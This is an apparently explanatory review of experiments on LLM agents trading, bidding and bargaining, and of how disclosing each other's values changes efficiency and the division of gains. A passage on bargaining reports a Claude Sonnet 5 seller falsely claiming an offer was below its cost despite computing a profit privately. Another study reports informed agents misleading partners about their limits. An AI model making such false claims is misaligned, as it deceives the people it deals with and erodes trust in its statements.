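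To decide whether a resource should move from A to B, the agents have to know whether B values it more than A does. Suppose A values a resource at 40 per unit and knows only that B ranks it third of ten. B's value could be 70, in which case each unit moved adds 30 to their combined value, or 20, in which case each unit moved subtracts 20. A can't tell which from the ranking, because it only orders B's own values, but could tell from B's exact value.

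With ten resources, full disclosure led to better proposals than coarse disclosure in all ten models and to higher realized gains in nine; GPT-6 Sol's gains barely changed. GPT-5.1, which had lost nearly 9 points in the two-resource markets, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. The extra resources also changed which trades were possible and how much each side could extract, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a harder search. It also comes from only six underlying markets, all built from two-resource markets in which B had the greater opportunity to extract.

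The researchers draw a design rule from such results and call it decision-relevant sufficiency. Under this rule, agents should get enough information to identify useful actions, and a designer should judge any further detail by its effect on outcomes.

Agents can also supply missing information by talking. A further test on six two-resource markets varied conversation length from two messages, where A makes one offer and B can only accept or refuse it, to twelve. The longer conversation raised GPT-5.1's realized gains by 30.6 points under least disclosure and by 2.8 points under full disclosure. Eight of the ten models benefited more from longer conversations under least disclosure than under full disclosure; the exceptions were GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7.

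Conversation also lets agents resist extraction. In one exchange between two GPT-5.1 agents who knew each other's exact values, one agent described its counteroffer as "more balanced" although it raised that agent's own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent could check this claim because it knew both sides' values. It objected, and they settled on more even terms.

Adding a mediator reverses the effect of disclosure. The mediator is a third copy of the model that proposes a trade meant to maximize the total, which A and B each privately accept or reject. The researchers compared this with direct negotiation for four models, on the 30 markets where B had the greater opportunity to extract. When the agents negotiated directly, all four models reached a higher total with rankings than with exact values. The mediator did best with exact values and came close to the maximum.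 With less information, direct negotiation did better than mediation, because the mediator could not ask questions and had to guess. The mediator differs from the negotiators in its goal as well as its position, so the comparison does not show that moving the information to a third party is enough to reverse the effect.

Most of these tests pair a model with itself, but agents from different companies will probably run on different models. The researchers therefore also tested every pairing of four models (Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash). In two-resource trade, full disclosure raised the gains of the Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 pair by 10.8 to 23.8 points, depending on the group of markets. It lowered the gains of the GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash pair by 9.6 points in both groups with unequal opportunities and barely changed them in the group with equal opportunities.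 For the other four pairs, the effect ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 10.7.

### How a profitable trade fails in an auction

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices. Erdogan and colleagues used three buyers who each want one unit and three sellers who each have one. A buyer has a value, the most the unit is worth to it, and a seller has a cost. All six submit a price at the same time, without talking, and there is only one round. Buyers cannot bid above their value, and sellers cannot ask for less than their cost. The auction then clears as follows:

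1. It ranks the bids from highest to lowest and the asking prices from lowest to highest.
2. It compares the highest bid with the lowest ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, the two trade at the midpoint.
3. It moves on to the second-highest bid and the second-lowest ask, and then to the third of each.
4. It stops at the first pair whose bid is below the ask.

The midpoint rule rewards some exaggeration. A buyer who lowers its bid by 10 pays 5 less, provided that it still trades with the same seller. Economists call this shading. Suppose the values are 95, 80 and 70 and the costs are 10, 20 and 30. Here is what happens when the traders exaggerate a little, and when they exaggerate a lot:

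| Buyer's value, seller's cost | Gain from trade | Small exaggeration: bid, ask | Result | Large exaggeration: bid, ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 10 | 85 | 85, 20 | Trade at 52.5 | 60, 40 | Trade at 50 |
| 80, 20 | 60 | 70, 30 | Trade at 50 | 52, 48 | Trade at 50 |
| 70, 30 | 40 | 60, 40 | Trade at 50 | 40, 55 | No trade |

With small exaggerations, all three pairs trade and gain the full 185. With large ones, the third buyer bids 40 for an item worth 70 to it, and the third seller asks 55 for an item that costs it 30. They don't trade, although any price between 30 and 70 would have benefited both, and the total gain drops to 145, or 78% of the maximum.

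For auctions, candidate quality (*Q*) measures the total gain if every profitable pair formed by the price rankings traded, even where the bid is below the ask. It is 100% in both cases here, because buyers with higher values still bid more and sellers with lower costs still ask less. The realization gap therefore accounts for all of the missing 22%. *Q* can't fall as long as exaggeration doesn't change the order of the traders, so in the auctions it is weak evidence of how well a model reasons.

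Traders who know each other's exact values must still settle on a price, because many prices would work. If all six traders in the example named the same price, anywhere from 30 to 70, every pair would trade. Each of these common prices is a Nash equilibrium, because a trader who changed only its own price would either lose the trade with a less generous offer or give money away with a more generous one. Buyers prefer the low prices and sellers the high ones, and they cannot discuss which to use, so if buyers offer 40 and sellers ask for 60, nobody trades.

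### What exact values did to the auctions

Erdogan and colleagues ran 30 auction markets per model and disclosure level. Full disclosure reduced realized gains for nine of the ten models, with Gemini 3.7 Flash the only exception:

| Model | Coarse disclosure (rankings) | Full disclosure (exact values) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
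| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Candidate quality stayed above 99% for every model at both levels, so nearly all of the loss came from profitable pairs whose prices did not meet. With exact values, every model's sellers asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. The auction prompt includes an instruction for each trader to maximize its expected payoff but lacks the trading prompt's step-by-step advice, so coaching is a less likely explanation for the auction results.

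The effect of full disclosure depended on the margin, the gain from the last profitable pair. The study used equal numbers of markets with narrow (2 to 8 points), medium (12 to 24) and wide (35 to 50) margins. In wide-margin markets, full disclosure reduced the number of completed trades for nine models and left it unchanged for Claude Sonnet 5. Several models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed more trades under full disclosure when margins were narrow.

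The range of workable prices may explain this. Suppose the last buyer's value is 52 and the last seller's cost is 47. If they know only the rankings and each exaggerates by 3, the buyer bids 49, the seller asks 50, and they don't trade. If they know the exact values, both can see that only a price from 47 to 52 works, so they have just 5 points to bargain over. In the wide-margin example above, exact values show the traders 40 points to bargain over. Missing a wide-margin trade also forfeits larger gains, and the averages in the table weight each market by the gains available in it.

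The researchers also tested four models on 15 markets where all traders knew the rankings but only one side received exact values. This raised the informed side's share of the realized gains in every model, whether that side was the buyers or the sellers. It is the study's most direct evidence that agents use exact values to capture gains. However, everyone knew which side had the extra information, so part of the shift could come from the uninformed side giving way.

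The auction results were more uniform when different models played each other. The researchers paired the same four models as in the trade test, with one model playing the buyers and the other playing the sellers. All six pairings realized less under full disclosure, by 4.9 to 14.6 points. This includes the three pairings with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had benefited from exact values when it traded with copies of itself.

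### Markets where traders can try again

A trader who asks too much in a one-round auction has no chance to correct the mistake. Most research on double auctions with people instead lets traders call out bids and asks, improve on one another's offers and repeat the market several times. Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people who know only their own values and costs quickly approach the competitive price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer and, in theory, the total gain is largest.

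Smith later found that prices could stop converging reliably when traders knew everyone's values and costs. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* (Kimbrough and Smyth, 2018) reviews four of his early sessions with this result. These markets were designed so that one side would take the entire gain at the competitive price. Smith thought that sellers who could see this held out for more, while buyers gave way, perhaps out of fairness or for fear of losing the deal.

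Kimbrough and Smyth ran new sessions with four buyers and four sellers who had full information about supply and demand. In one version, each unit was worth $17.70 to every buyer and cost every seller $15.40. Sellers had five more units than buyers demanded, so the competitive price was $15.40. By the fifth and last period, the average price was $15.44 and trade reached 98% of the volume that theory predicts. Prices stayed well away from the competitive level only in markets where a single trader could move the price by holding back units. The same gap appeared in those markets when traders did not know each other's values, so Kimbrough and Smyth attribute it to market power rather than disclosure.

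People in these sessions could see an offer fail and make a better one. LLM agents might recover the same way if they had more rounds, but another experiment gives reason to doubt it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's 1962 design with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all copies of one model. Each agent knew only its own value or cost and could see the history of offers. The market ran for five rounds of up to 300 turns each, and the results are averages over ten runs.

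| Model | Realized gains, round 1 | Realized gains, round 5 | Lowest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 79% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily. Agents usually beat the standing offer by one cent, the smallest useful step. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited to trade until the bid and the ask had almost met, and rounds often ended with profitable trades still available. A higher limit on turns might have allowed more trades.

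These agents held out for better prices without knowing anyone else's value, so knowing exact values is not the only reason LLM traders overreach. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested in both studies, realized 97% of the gains in the one-round auction when it knew the rankings, and between 58% and 83% in the repeated market when it knew only its own value. The two markets differ in size and rules as well as in information, and Struski and colleagues did not test agents that could see one another's values.

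## Bargaining over a price when the other side's limit is known

When a buyer and a seller haggle over one item that costs the seller *c* and is worth *v* to the buyer, any deal creates the same total gain, *v* − *c*. The price *p* only divides that gain, with *p* − *c* going to the seller and *v* − *p* to the buyer. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Disclosing the other side's limit can therefore change only whether they agree and how they split the gain.

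Erdogan and colleagues tested their ten models on 15 pairs of costs and values, all of which allowed a profitable deal. Each model negotiated every pair twice, once with the seller starting and once with the buyer, for a total of 30 negotiations at each combination of disclosure level and message limit. The agents took turns sending messages, with a limit of two, four or six in total, and the last message could only accept or reject. At every disclosure level, agents knew that costs and values were equally likely to be anything from 20 to 100. Coarse disclosure added only that a mutually profitable price existed.

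### What theory predicts for a single offer

With a limit of two messages, one agent names a price and the other accepts or rejects it. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 goes first. Under coarse disclosure, it knows only that the buyer's value is between 40 and 100. If it asks for *p*, the buyer accepts with probability (100 − *p*)/60, so the seller's expected gain is (*p* − 40)(100 − *p*)/60. The expected gain is highest at a price of 70, which half of the possible buyers will refuse.

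Under full disclosure, the seller can ask for slightly less than the buyer's value. A buyer with a value of 60 would have refused a price of 70, but now gets an offer just below 60 and gains a little by accepting. A buyer with a value of 90 would have bought at 70 and gained 20, but now pays almost 90. If both sides only maximize their own gain, full disclosure raises the agreement rate from 50% to 100% and leaves the buyer with almost no gain.

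### A score for balance

A measure of total gains cannot distinguish an even price from a lopsided one. Erdogan and colleagues therefore use a score based on John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, in which the solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here the product is (*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*). It is largest at the midpoint price, where each side gains half and the product is (*v* − *c*)²/4. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalized Nash score:

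4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

For a cost of 40 and a value of 80, a price of 60 scores 4 × 20 × 20 / 1,600 = 1, and a price of 76 scores 4 × 4 × 36 / 1,600 = 0.36.

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 68 | 28 | 12 | 0.84 |
| 76 | 36 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 78 | 38 | 2 | 0.19 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A low average score can come from failed negotiations or lopsided deals, so the researchers also report the agreement rate and the average score among completed deals. Multiplying the two gives the overall average.

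### More deals, but less even ones

For two of the models, full disclosure had the effect that theory predicts for a single offer, although these agents could exchange several:

| | Agreement rate, coarse → full | Score among deals, coarse → full | Overall score, coarse → full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | 70% → 93.3% | 0.84 → 0.24 | 0.59 → 0.22 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | 80% → 100% | 0.89 → 0.17 | 0.71 → 0.17 |

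A 70–30 split scores 0.84, and a split of about 94–6 scores 0.24. The most balanced offer in each Grok 4.7 negotiation scored 0.97 on average under full disclosure, up from 0.79 under coarse disclosure, but the agents then settled on much less balanced prices.

With full disclosure and a limit of six messages, seven of the ten models improved, including GPT-6 Sol, whose overall score rose from 0.71 to 0.83. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 got worse.

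Whether GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 became more cooperative depends on the measure. If cooperation means making the group better off, then accepting any price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value is cooperative, because it raises the total payoff from zero to *v* − *c*. By that standard, full disclosure increased cooperation in both models. But the agreement rate doesn't show that either agent gave up points for the other's sake. An agent that accepts 1 point instead of 0 is playing its best response, and so is an agent that offers only 1 point because it expects the other to accept.

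The extra deals under full disclosure also did not make up for the weaker side's smaller share. A deal's Nash score is at least twice the smaller share, so GPT-5.1's average score of 0.24 under full disclosure means that the side that got less received at most 12% of the gain on average. The average score of 0.84 under coarse disclosure means that side received at least 30% on average. Counting failed negotiations as zero, the weaker side averaged at least 21% of the gain under coarse disclosure and at most 11% under full disclosure.

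### Why it matters who starts

The agent that starts a negotiation also has the last chance to make an offer, because every message limit is an even number and the final message can only accept or reject. Its advantage shows in the share of the gain that sellers received when the two sides agreed:

| | Seller starts | Buyer starts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two messages, coarse | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.1, two messages, full | 97.3% | 0.4% |
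| GPT-5.1, six messages, full | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages, full | 98.7% | 17.4% |

Under coarse disclosure, a seller that followed the single-offer calculation above would get about 69% of the gain on average when the buyer accepted, close to GPT-5.1's 68.8%. The match may be partly luck, since the researchers selected markets to include small, medium and large gains. Under full disclosure, GPT-5.1 took nearly all of the gain as either buyer or seller, again as the theory predicts.

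Longer conversations made the deals more even for most models. Under full disclosure, when the message limit rose from two to six, the score among deals rose from 0.06 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol, from 0.02 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Luna and from 0.24 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5. Purely self-interested reasoning does not explain this change. With either message limit, an agent that will make the last offer and knows the other's price limit can reject every earlier offer and then demand almost the whole gain. Grok 4.7's results stayed close to that prediction, while those of GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 moved well away from it.

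GPT-5.1 fell in between. In six-message negotiations between two copies of the model, the starting agent used its last offer in 17 of 30 cases under full disclosure and raised its demand in 13 of them. Under coarse disclosure, it used its last offer in 5 cases and raised its demand in 2. GPT-5.1 behaved similarly when it started against other models, raising its demand in 53 of 70 last offers under full disclosure and 19 of 49 under coarse disclosure. Disclosure also affects which negotiations reach the last offer, so these counts do not isolate a response to the deadline.

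### Narrow and wide gaps between the limits

As in the narrow-margin auctions, exact values can help agents find one of the few workable prices when their limits are close together. Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another. In markets with a gain of 15 or less, full disclosure raised the overall score of all six pairings by 7.7 to 77.7 points on a 100-point scale. In markets with a gain above 35, it lowered the scores of the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 by 13.3 to 28.4 points and raised those of the other three by 1.7 to 8.8.

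Knowing the other side's exact value also lets an agent check its claims. In one negotiation under least disclosure, a GPT-5.1 buyer with a value of 26.6 faced a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4. The buyer offered 25, and the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. The buyer took the claim into account in its own reasoning and raised its offer only to 26. The seller refused, and both got nothing. A buyer under full disclosure would have known that the claim was false. The researchers don't treat this single conversation as proof of intent to deceive.

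Shapira and colleagues also found that agents reached better outcomes when they knew each other's valuations. In the price negotiation in their *GLEE* benchmark, some pairs have no profitable deal, so efficiency means trading when both sides can gain and walking away when they cannot. The researchers used a regression across models and market rules to separate the effect of knowing both valuations from that of the other rules. This knowledge raised efficiency by about 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the number of rounds and whether agents could send messages.

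The benchmark's fairness score changed little, but it is a weak test of how agents split the gain because it measures the price's distance from the midpoint relative to the general price scale, not the gain. With a scale of 100, if an item is worth 100 to the seller and 120 to the buyer, a sale at 120 still scores 0.96 out of 1 even though the seller takes the whole gain, and a failed negotiation scores 1.

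In another *GLEE* game, two agents divide a sum that loses value with each round of delay. Revealing how fast the other side's payoff shrinks lowered efficiency by about 1 to 3 points and fairness by about 3 to 4. The agents already know how much there is to divide, so this information does little to help them find an acceptable deal. It mainly shows which side is under more pressure to settle.

### When only one side knows the other's limit

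Erdogan and colleagues also gave exact values to one agent and only the least information to the other. With two messages and the seller starting, an informed seller gained more than under coarse disclosure in all ten models. When the buyer started, the informed seller gained the same or less in nine of the ten. In that case the seller can only accept or reject the buyer's offer, so it needs to know the price and its own cost, but not the buyer's value. The comparison with coarse disclosure changes what both sides know, because the uninformed agents were also no longer assured that a profitable price existed.

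*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that not knowing the other side's limit could even be an advantage. In its game, a buyer and a seller bargain over groceries and household goods, such as rice and soap. Each sends a message and a price at the same time, for up to six rounds. As in the auctions, they trade at the midpoint once the bid reaches the ask. An agent that doesn't know the other's limit still knows the range it comes from. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal is always possible.

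Copies of one model played both roles, with 80 trials per condition. The table gives average shares of the gain, counting failed negotiations as zero:

| | Buyer's share: both know | Buyer's share: only the seller knows | Seller's share: both know | Seller's share: only the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 48% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 44% | 64% |
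| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 46% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 50% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 43% | 64% |

For every language model and in both roles, the side that didn't know the other's limit got more than half of the gain, and more than it got when both sides knew each other's limits. Standard economic models of similar games predict that the informed side will take most of the gain. Agreement rates were between 97.5% and 100% in all conditions, so disclosure mainly affected the split.

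The researchers trace the result to the agents' offers. A buyer that knows only the range for a rice seller's limit may open near $1.20, even if the seller can't go below $1.80. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in 66% to 71% of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew each other's limits. They later made concessions, but from a more favorable starting point. Informed agents opened less aggressively than they did when both sides knew, and they conceded more. They also misled their partners about their own limits, but this did not get them a better price.

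To check whether the messages were responsible, the researchers had GPT-5.2 agents exchange only price offers. Removing the messages cut the uninformed buyer's advantage by about half but did not significantly change the uninformed seller's. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the offers.

The bargaining rules may partly explain why these results differ from the single-offer results. An informed seller that names a final price knows the highest price the buyer will accept, but with simultaneous offers, knowing the buyer's limit doesn't reveal the buyer's next bid. However, Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that preliminary trials with alternating offers gave similar results. They did not vary the width of the ranges, which could matter if uninformed agents anchor on the favorable end.

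Training can also change how well an agent uses what it knows. Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model, did not show the advantage of ignorance. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for its own share of the gain. When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, a trained buyer increased its share by 34 to 37 percentage points against an untrained seller. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, the agents closed fewer deals, and total gains fell by up to 14 points when only one side was informed.

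### When the buyer's demand stays private

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a supply contract in which a buyer and a seller negotiate both a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether its customers will want about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Both know how patient the other is, meaning how much of its payoff it keeps after each round of delay. Since the researchers never revealed the buyer's demand to the seller, the study can't measure the effect of disclosure, but it does show how the agents' patience, which both sides know, affects the split.

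Nine models each negotiated against copies of themselves, and 98.9% of the 2,160 negotiations ended in agreement. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the experimental conditions explained, and the buyer's demand accounted for 2%. The agents reacted less to patience than theory predicts. Buyers facing a much more patient seller got 40% of the gain instead of the predicted 13%, and buyers facing a much less patient one got 71% instead of the predicted 91%. Going first made little difference, with buyers getting 54.1% when they went first and 52.8% when they went second. The agents could talk for ten rounds but usually settled in about three, so they rarely reached the last offer.

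The high agreement rate included some deals that left one party worse off than no deal, so they can't count as mutual gain. The weakest model from each provider accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations on average, despite instructions to refuse them, but the strongest models never did. Erdogan and colleagues automatically blocked similar mistakes. In their negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 8 of 90 cases under least disclosure, 5 of 90 under coarse disclosure, and none under full disclosure.

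### People who know each other's prizes

Experiments with people had already shown that telling bargainers each other's payoffs can change the split they agree on, even when each already knows their own. In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) review their 1979 experiment, in which pairs of students divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal cash prize, and both students got nothing if they failed to agree. In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. Nash's theory predicts a 50–50 split of the tickets whatever the prizes are, because its prediction depends only on each player's own chance of winning.

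Students who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost evenly. When both students knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets on average and the other about 33. A 75–25 split would have given them equal expected winnings. In a second experiment, students divided chips worth one cent to one player and three cents to the other. The player with the one-cent chips received an average of 42 more chips than the other player when both knew the values, and only 2 more when they did not. The instructions told these students that "your objective should be to maximize your own earnings", much like the instructions to the LLM agents.

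*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a related 1981 experiment in which some players learned how many chips the other player's prize contained but not what the chips were worth. This information had no significant effect on the split. People seem to have responded to how the amounts of money compared rather than to just any number about the other side.

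Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested one-sided disclosure with prizes of $20 and $5. The split depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes. Lecture slides titled Stanford's *Nash Bargaining* list how often the players failed to agree:

| Who knew both prizes | Players knew who had this information | Players did not know |
|---|---|---|
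| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Bargaining failed most often when only the $5 player knew both prizes and neither player was sure what the other knew. This was probably because the $5 player asked for more than half and the $20 player saw no justification for it.

Disclosure therefore moved people toward equal money, but it moved GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 toward giving nearly everything to the agent that started. The games differ too much to attribute this contrast to the players alone. Full disclosure in price bargaining reveals the worst deal the other side would accept, while learning the size of someone's prize does not. The students could also make offers at any time during a 12-minute session, so neither side was guaranteed the last offer.

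Roth and Schoumaker suspected that information about prizes works by changing what people expect the other side to accept. They tested this with prizes of $40 and $10, which both players knew. For the first 15 games, each person unknowingly played against a computer. The programs accustomed one group to splits that gave the $10 player about 80% of the tickets, and another group to even splits. Players then faced members of their own group, with each person's recent record on display. The two groups reached different agreements although they had the same information about the prizes.

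## Repeated games in which agents are not given the payoffs

In a one-round game, a player that doesn't see the payoffs can't learn them. Over many rounds, it can learn its own payoffs by trying actions, and learn how the other player behaves without seeing that player's payoffs. LLM agents in several experiments have reached equilibria this way, and some have cooperated. Two of the main studies used prompts that recommended cooperation, so the agents did not have to discover it from experience.

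### When the chance of another round sustains cooperation

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, uses this version of the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability *δ*, and that both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A player that always cooperates expects to earn 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*). A player that defects earns 5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is an equilibrium if 3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5, which requires the chance of another round to be at least 40%. If the chance is 75%, cooperating earns an expected 12 and defecting earns 5.

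*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this condition for two sellers who could keep prices high together. The required chance, or equivalently the weight a player puts on the next round, is (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*), where *D* is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, *C* is the payoff from mutual cooperation and *P* is the payoff during punishment. For the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 50%.

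Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. The threat of retaliation fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both defect in it. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) applies this argument to a 15-round game, but it did not tell its models how long the game would last, and they cooperated about 90% of the time through round 15.

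A player needs only its own payoffs to check whether the condition holds for itself, and a record of past play can help it predict how the other player will react to a defection.

### Low regret without a payoff table

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of learning from payoffs in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, mainly with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They withheld the payoff table, but after each round they told each player what every one of its actions would have earned against the others' strategies in that round. Each player therefore learned about actions it hadn't tried, but didn't see anyone else's payoffs.

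The outcome measure was regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing its single best action in every round. A player that earned 60 over 20 rounds but could have earned 70 with its best action has a regret of 10, or 0.5 per round. If a player is learning, its regret per round should shrink toward zero.

Park and colleagues found this pattern in most of their games. They tested six standard types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma, and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. The models' regret was often lower than that of two standard learning algorithms. In a separate test without other players, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed to learn when the researchers always penalized the action the model considered most likely to succeed.

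When every player's regret per round approaches zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium, though of a looser kind than Nash's. In a long prisoner's dilemma, a model can keep its regret low only by defecting in nearly every round. For example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who cooperate for 20 rounds earn 60 each. Regret is measured against the 100 that each would have earned by always defecting if the other had kept cooperating rather than retaliating. Each cooperator therefore has a regret of 40, while two players who always defect have none.

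The information that Park and colleagues gave their models resembles the payoff curve that reduced cooperation in Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea's experiment with people.

### Guessing a strategy and a payoff table

Kang tested a method that takes future rounds into account. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, played each of five games 20 times. They saw each other's actions but could not send messages. Every game lasted at least 200 rounds, and after each round from then on there was a 75% chance of another.

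The method is called posterior-sampling best response. In each round, it works as follows:

1. The model reads the history and a menu of possible strategies, such as "defect every round", and names one that the opponent might be following.
2. If the payoffs are hidden, a program draws one plausible table of the agent's own payoffs, based on what the agent has earned so far. If the payoffs are known, it uses the real table.
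3. The program simulates each strategy the agent could follow against the guessed opponent and adds up the agent's payoffs.
4. The agent plays the current action from the strategy that scored highest.

Kang compared this method with two simpler ones. In the base method, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning mode switched off. In the predict-then-act method, it predicted the opponent's next action and then chose its own best action for that round.

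The paper also proves that agents using posterior-sampling best response eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof assumes that the opponent's real strategy is among the candidates each agent considers, that the history eventually rules out all candidates except that strategy and any equivalent ones, and that agents carry out the plans they choose. If the payoffs are hidden, an agent's real payoffs must also be among the candidates it considers. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, and permanent mutual defection would satisfy it.

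In the experiment with hidden payoffs, each agent saw its own payoff after every round, with random noise added, but never saw the other agent's. For each combination of actions, the program considered nine possible payoffs, evenly spaced around the true one. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the candidates for a true payoff of 3 would run from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5. The program assigned higher probability to candidates that fit the observations better. With that noise, ten observations averaging 3 would make 3 about 148 times as likely as 2, if both started equally likely.

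The other four games cover different kinds of cooperation:

- In the Battle of the Sexes, two players each do better if they choose the same option but disagree about which one.
- In the promotion game, two brands do best by taking turns to cut their prices.
- In the Samaritan game, a helper wants a recipient to work, but the recipient would rather accept help and shirk.
- In the lemons game, a seller is tempted to pass off low-quality goods on a buyer.

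For each game, Kang chose a cooperative pattern as the target. In the prisoner's dilemma, the target was mutual cooperation, with three rounds of retaliation if someone defected. The table gives the percentage of late rounds (190 to 200) in which both agents followed the target, first with the payoffs given and then with them hidden:

| Game | Base | Predict-then-act | Posterior-sampling best response |
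|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 → 0 | 0 → 15.0 | 99.5 → 72.7 |
| Promotion | 0 → 0 | 0 → 3.6 | 100 → 75.9 |
| Samaritan | 0 → 5.0 | 0 → 4.5 | 99.5 → 79.1 |
| Lemons | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 5.0 | 100 → 75.0 |

With posterior-sampling best response, hiding the payoffs reduced cooperation by 20 to 27 percentage points, but cooperation stayed above 70% in every game. The simpler methods rarely produced cooperation, with or without the payoffs. This is expected of predict-then-act in the prisoner's dilemma, because it considers only the current round.

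Hiding payoffs affected equilibrium play less than cooperation. Kang also counted rounds that matched either the cooperative target or a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. With hidden payoffs, posterior-sampling best response scored 100% on this measure in four games and 90.5% in the Samaritan game. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count, so the 27.3% of late rounds without mutual cooperation must all have been mutual defection. The base agents also scored 100% in that game, entirely by defecting.

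Agents that keep cooperating never observe the payoffs from defecting, which may explain part of the drop in cooperation. Suppose again that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The program could then draw a payoff of 7 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 0 for mutual defection. The threat of permanent retaliation would then be enough to deter defection only if the chance of another round were at least 80%, and the actual chance was 75%. Kang attributes the drop more generally to agents having to learn the incentives while coordinating with each other.

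### What the cooperative prompt does to the comparison

In both conditions, the prompt named the cooperative strategy and told the agent to "strongly expect" the other player to follow it. Kang included this instruction to test whether agents could carry out a cooperative plan when they expected cooperation. The results don't show that agents would have found such a plan by themselves. Agents using the simpler methods also received the instruction, so it was not enough by itself to produce cooperation.

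The instruction also makes the payoff table less important. An agent could use the table to work out that both players gain from cooperating and that the other player has a reason to keep cooperating, but agents without the table still learned from the prompt which cooperative strategy to expect. The drop of 20 to 27 points may therefore understate how much hidden payoffs would hinder agents that had to find the cooperative outcome themselves.

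The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of seeing the other player's payoffs. Step 3 adds up only the agent's own payoffs in both conditions, so the other player's payoffs could matter only through the model's guess in step 1. As in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's experiment, the hidden condition also withholds the agent's own payoffs, which probably causes most of the drop.

The program, not the language model, inferred the payoffs, starting from candidates centered on the correct values. A language model that had to infer payoffs from noisy results without this help would have a harder task.

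### Agents that assume others earn what they do

In Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, each agent knew the formula for its own payoff but not for anyone else's. The agents were copies of Gemini Pro in separate sessions, so none could read another's prompt or reasoning.

In one game, two agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent's share was its bid divided by the sum of the two bids, and its payoff was twice its share minus its bid. In the Nash equilibrium both bid 0.5, so each gets half the resource and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9.

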